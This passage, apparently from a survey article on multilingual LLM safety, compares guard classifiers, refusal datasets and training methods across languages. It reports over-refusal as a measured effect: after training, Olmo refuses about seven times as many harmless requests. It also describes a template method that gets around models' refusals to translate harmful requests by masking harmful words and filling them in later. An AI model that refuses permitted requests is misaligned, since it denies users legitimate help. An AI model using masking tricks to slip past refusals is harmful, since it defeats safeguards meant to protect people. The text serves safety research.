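SEA-Guard's clearest lead over PolyGuard, which was trained largely on translated English data, is on taboos in the local languages, where SEA-Guard-12B scores 21 points higher. But ShieldGemma 27B, designed mainly for English, comes close to SEA-Guard. On taboos, it beats SEA-Guard-4B in English and SEA-Guard-8B in the local languages. A larger base model may already contain much of the knowledge in the regional examples, although ShieldGemma is far behind SEA-Guard on responses.

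The guards also have different base models, and two of the three SEA-Guard models started from one already adapted to Southeast Asia. Tasawong and colleagues did not train the same base model on translated data, so the comparison cannot show how much of the lead comes from the new examples. The same five people also wrote SEA-SafeguardBench, and its notion of a "sensitive" text resembles the one in SEA-Guard's training data. On translated WildGuardMix prompts from another team, SEA-Guard-12B still led Qwen3Guard-8B in the local languages, by 96.9 to 94.4. That result is more independent, but it gives little evidence of how the guards handle local harms.

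At the thresholds the team used, SEA-Guard-12B's advantage depends on the kind of prompt. On prompts about local subjects in local languages, it has an F1 of 91.0, compared with 82.9 for PolyGuard, and flags under 1% of safe prompts. On English prompts about taboos, its F1 is 45.6, below Llama Guard 3's 49.4, because it flags 56% of the prompts the benchmark does not count as harmful. Many of those are "sensitive" prompts, so some operators might want them flagged.

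SEA-Guard's training data contains no general safety examples. In preliminary experiments, adding some made the guard worse on local content, though Tasawong and colleagues give no figures. If the effect is real, a developer who adds a small local dataset to a large translated one could lose much of the local data's benefit. Separate guards for general and local harms, or a mix weighted towards local examples, might avoid this.

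### Two pipelines from Alibaba

Alibaba's two guard teams also rely on machine labels, but much of their multilingual data is translated. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* says that several Qwen models labelled the examples and the team combined their votes. The combined labels reached an F1 above 0.9 on a small human-labelled set, but the report gives no breakdown by language. The team then translated the data into 15 more languages and checked the translations with software, an LLM judge and some manual review. Chinese and English make up almost half of the training data. Thai makes up 2.5%, and all languages outside the largest 13 together make up 5.6%.

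A vote among models cancels some individual mistakes. But these models come from one company and probably share much of their training data, so they may all miss the same Burmese insult. The team later had Qwen3-32B correct the labels, but it is also a Qwen model and so not an independent check.

The "controversial" label also comes from disagreement between models. The team split the data in half and trained two guards on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones. The report contradicts itself about which mix makes a guard stricter. Each pair labelled the half it had not been trained on, and the team labelled an item controversial if the two guards disagreed. The label therefore marks items close to a guard's decision boundary, which may not be the ones people in Thailand or Indonesia would argue about.

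*YuFeng-XGuard* used models from more than one company. DeepSeek-V3 translated BeaverTails, a safety dataset of questions and answers, into 25 languages, including Swahili, Hebrew and Estonian. A verifier model compared each translation with its original, and *YuFeng-XGuard* dropped pairs whose labels did not match. An annotator model then gave each remaining example a risk category and a reason, and the verifier checked those too. Some of the reasoning starts by translating the text into English, because the paper found that models tend to reason that way. This may help with a poorly supported language, but the judgment then depends on what meaning the translation preserves.

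When an example's new label reversed the original, either one of them was wrong or the two followed different rules. The team removed some of these examples, about 10% of the data. This makes the training set more consistent, but it also discards cases in which the model may have corrected an English label.

Both guards do well on translated multilingual tests. Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode has a higher average F1 on prompts (85.7 compared with 83.9), while YuFeng-XGuard-8B scores higher on responses (83.8 compared with 78.5). Those tests largely reuse English examples or categories, so they cannot show which pipeline handles local harms better. The smaller YuFeng-XGuard learned by imitating the larger one, so both may repeat any mistakes the annotator model made.

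### Refusals filtered by guard models

Developers also use labels made by models to train the main model to refuse. The refusal dataset of Krasnodębska and colleagues, described earlier, covers Llama Guard's 14 categories of harm in 12 European languages. It pairs each harmful request with a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful reply as the rejected one. The team filtered the examples with Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard, so the safety labels come from two guards whose categories and training data are largely English in origin.

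To see what the training added, the team started from versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusals other developers had removed. The table shows the attack success rate in six languages that the paper treats as low-resource: Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training data | Examples | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 3.3% | 9.1% |
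| Six larger languages, including English | 17,334 | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 6.0% | 0.8% |

For the larger model, training on data in all 12 languages worked best. That training set was also 12 times the size of the English one, so the language mix may explain only part of the difference. For the smaller model, English-only training beat the full mix, but it also reduced the share of answers in the user's language by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian.

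The team's manual audit found no invalid refusals, but it found signs that guard errors vary by language. At least one guard had labelled every rejected answer unsafe. A researcher read 100 examples per language, using machine translation into English, and judged 93 of the English rejected answers dangerous but only 57 of the German and 63 of the French. The guards therefore seem to have flagged many harmless German replies, and they may have done the same when they scored the final test.

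### A model teaching itself from English

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, use no outside labels or written answers. Their method uses two copies of one model, a student and a teacher. The student receives a harmful request in, say, Bengali. The teacher receives the same request with its English version and is instructed to reason in English before answering in Bengali. Training moves the student's word-by-word probabilities towards the teacher's.

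Some words matter more than others for a refusal, so the method gives each token a weight:

w = w_T × w_S

Here w_T is high when the teacher is confident about the next token, and w_S is one minus the probability the student gives the teacher's top choice. If w_T is 0.9 and the student gives the teacher's top choice, "cannot", a probability of 0.2, the weight is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the student already gives it 0.95, the weight is 0.045. Training therefore concentrates on the points where the student is about to depart from a refusal.

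The team trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested four models in ten languages on MultiJail and a second set of harmful requests. Llama-3-8B's average failure rate on MultiJail fell from 21.2% to 2.0%. Without the token weights, it fell to 3.3%, so most of the gain comes from the transfer itself. In Swahili, which was not in the training data, the rate fell from 69.5% to 4.1%. The model's scores on general knowledge and maths did not fall, but the main tests did not measure whether it refused more harmless requests.

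Qwen3-8B shows the method's limits. Its failure rate in Swahili fell from 94.9% to 63.8%. Unlike most studies, this one counts unusable answers as failures, and they made up 57.1 of the 63.8 points. The model had learned to reason safely in English but could not write the refusal in Swahili.

The method relies on the model's own safety judgment in English, so if the model does not recognise a local scam in English, the method cannot help it recognise the scam in other languages. Qin and colleagues say the method needs strong safeguards in the source language and good translations of the requests. It would therefore suit a model that is safest in English better than the Grok models that Zhang and colleagues found to be least safe in English.

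One experiment shows how a teacher's errors can build up. The team normally kept the teacher fixed, but in this test they mixed a little of the student into Qwen3-8B's teacher after each step. The more they mixed in, the worse the results got. At the highest setting, the average failure rate reached 35.5%, compared with 10.0% for a fixed teacher and 21.7% before any training.

Another approach takes less compute because it leaves the model unchanged and trains only a safety prompt placed before each request. *Multilingual Collaborative Defense for Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained such a prompt with machine-translated requests in five languages and cut the success rate of Irish-language attacks on Qwen2.5-7B from 57% to 14% on one test.

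### One English template in 44 languages

*How I Aligned Your Model* (October 2026) uses templates to get around models' refusals to translate harmful requests. A model replaces the harmful words in an English request from WildGuardMix with a labelled gap, such as "type of illegal substance". It translates the now harmless text, then fills the gap in the new language. Filling it with harmful words recreates the original request, while harmless words produce a safe request with otherwise the same wording. Local names or events adapt the request to another country. Gemma 4 31B did most of the writing, and GPT-OSS-120B checked the results.

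Every version of a request takes its harm label from the English one. The paper acknowledges that a local reference, such as a regional slur, can make a request more serious than its label suggests. In a small check, speakers of 11 languages agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. A model trained on this data may therefore learn to answer some requests that local people would want it to refuse.

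The table shows four models before and after two stages of training. The harmful and harmless requests come from HarmBench and are in up to 60 languages. The original HarmBench requests were not in the training data.

| Model | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Maths score (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% to 1.4% | 10.3% to 6.3% | 63.3 to 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% to 1.3% | 23.2% to 6.0% | 80.2 to 72.4 |
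| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% to 2.9% | 2.7% to 19.8% | 83.0 to 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% to 2.0% | 4.5% to 5.3% | 84.0 to 68.5 |

All four models gave harmful answers less often, and they improved almost as much in languages outside the training set as in those in it. But all four also got worse at maths, and Olmo refused about seven times as many harmless requests.

The same pipeline produced the training and test prompts, which favours the trained models. Results were weaker on two tests from other teams. Llama's rate of unsafe answers fell from 0.8% to 0.5% on one, where there was little room to improve, and rose from 4.4% to 6.1% on the other, a test of toxic text. The large gains in the table may not carry over to other kinds of requests.

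The local references Gemma supplied exposed new weaknesses. With the rest of the wording held fixed, local and generic terms produced harmful answers about equally often, but fewer than half of the failures were the same. The idea of what was harmful, however, still came from the English request.

### When a machine label adds information

A machine label adds information if the labelling model draws on information about the text that the English label does not reflect, and if the developer lets that information change the label. SEA-Guard comes closest to meeting both conditions. It used a regional model to label prompts about subjects that English datasets mostly omit, and the resulting guards did much better than PolyGuard on taboos in local languages. But its filter discarded prompts whenever the model's label differed from the specification.

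Self-distillation and templates mainly transfer judgments made in English to other languages. That may be enough for a request about making a weapon, which is as dangerous in Swahili as in English. But transferring an English judgment doesn't help with a taboo or scam that the judgment doesn't cover.

Developers could learn more from the label disagreements they now tend to discard. Suppose a regional model relabels 1,000 translated examples and disagrees with the English label on 50 of them. Native speakers side with the regional model on 30 and with the English label on 20. Dropping all 50 would lose 30 corrections, while accepting all the new labels would add 20 mistakes. Having a native speaker judge each of the 50 once would cost $30, at two minutes per example and $18 an hour. The speakers would also need to check a random sample of the other 950, because some examples may have the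 same wrong label from both sources.
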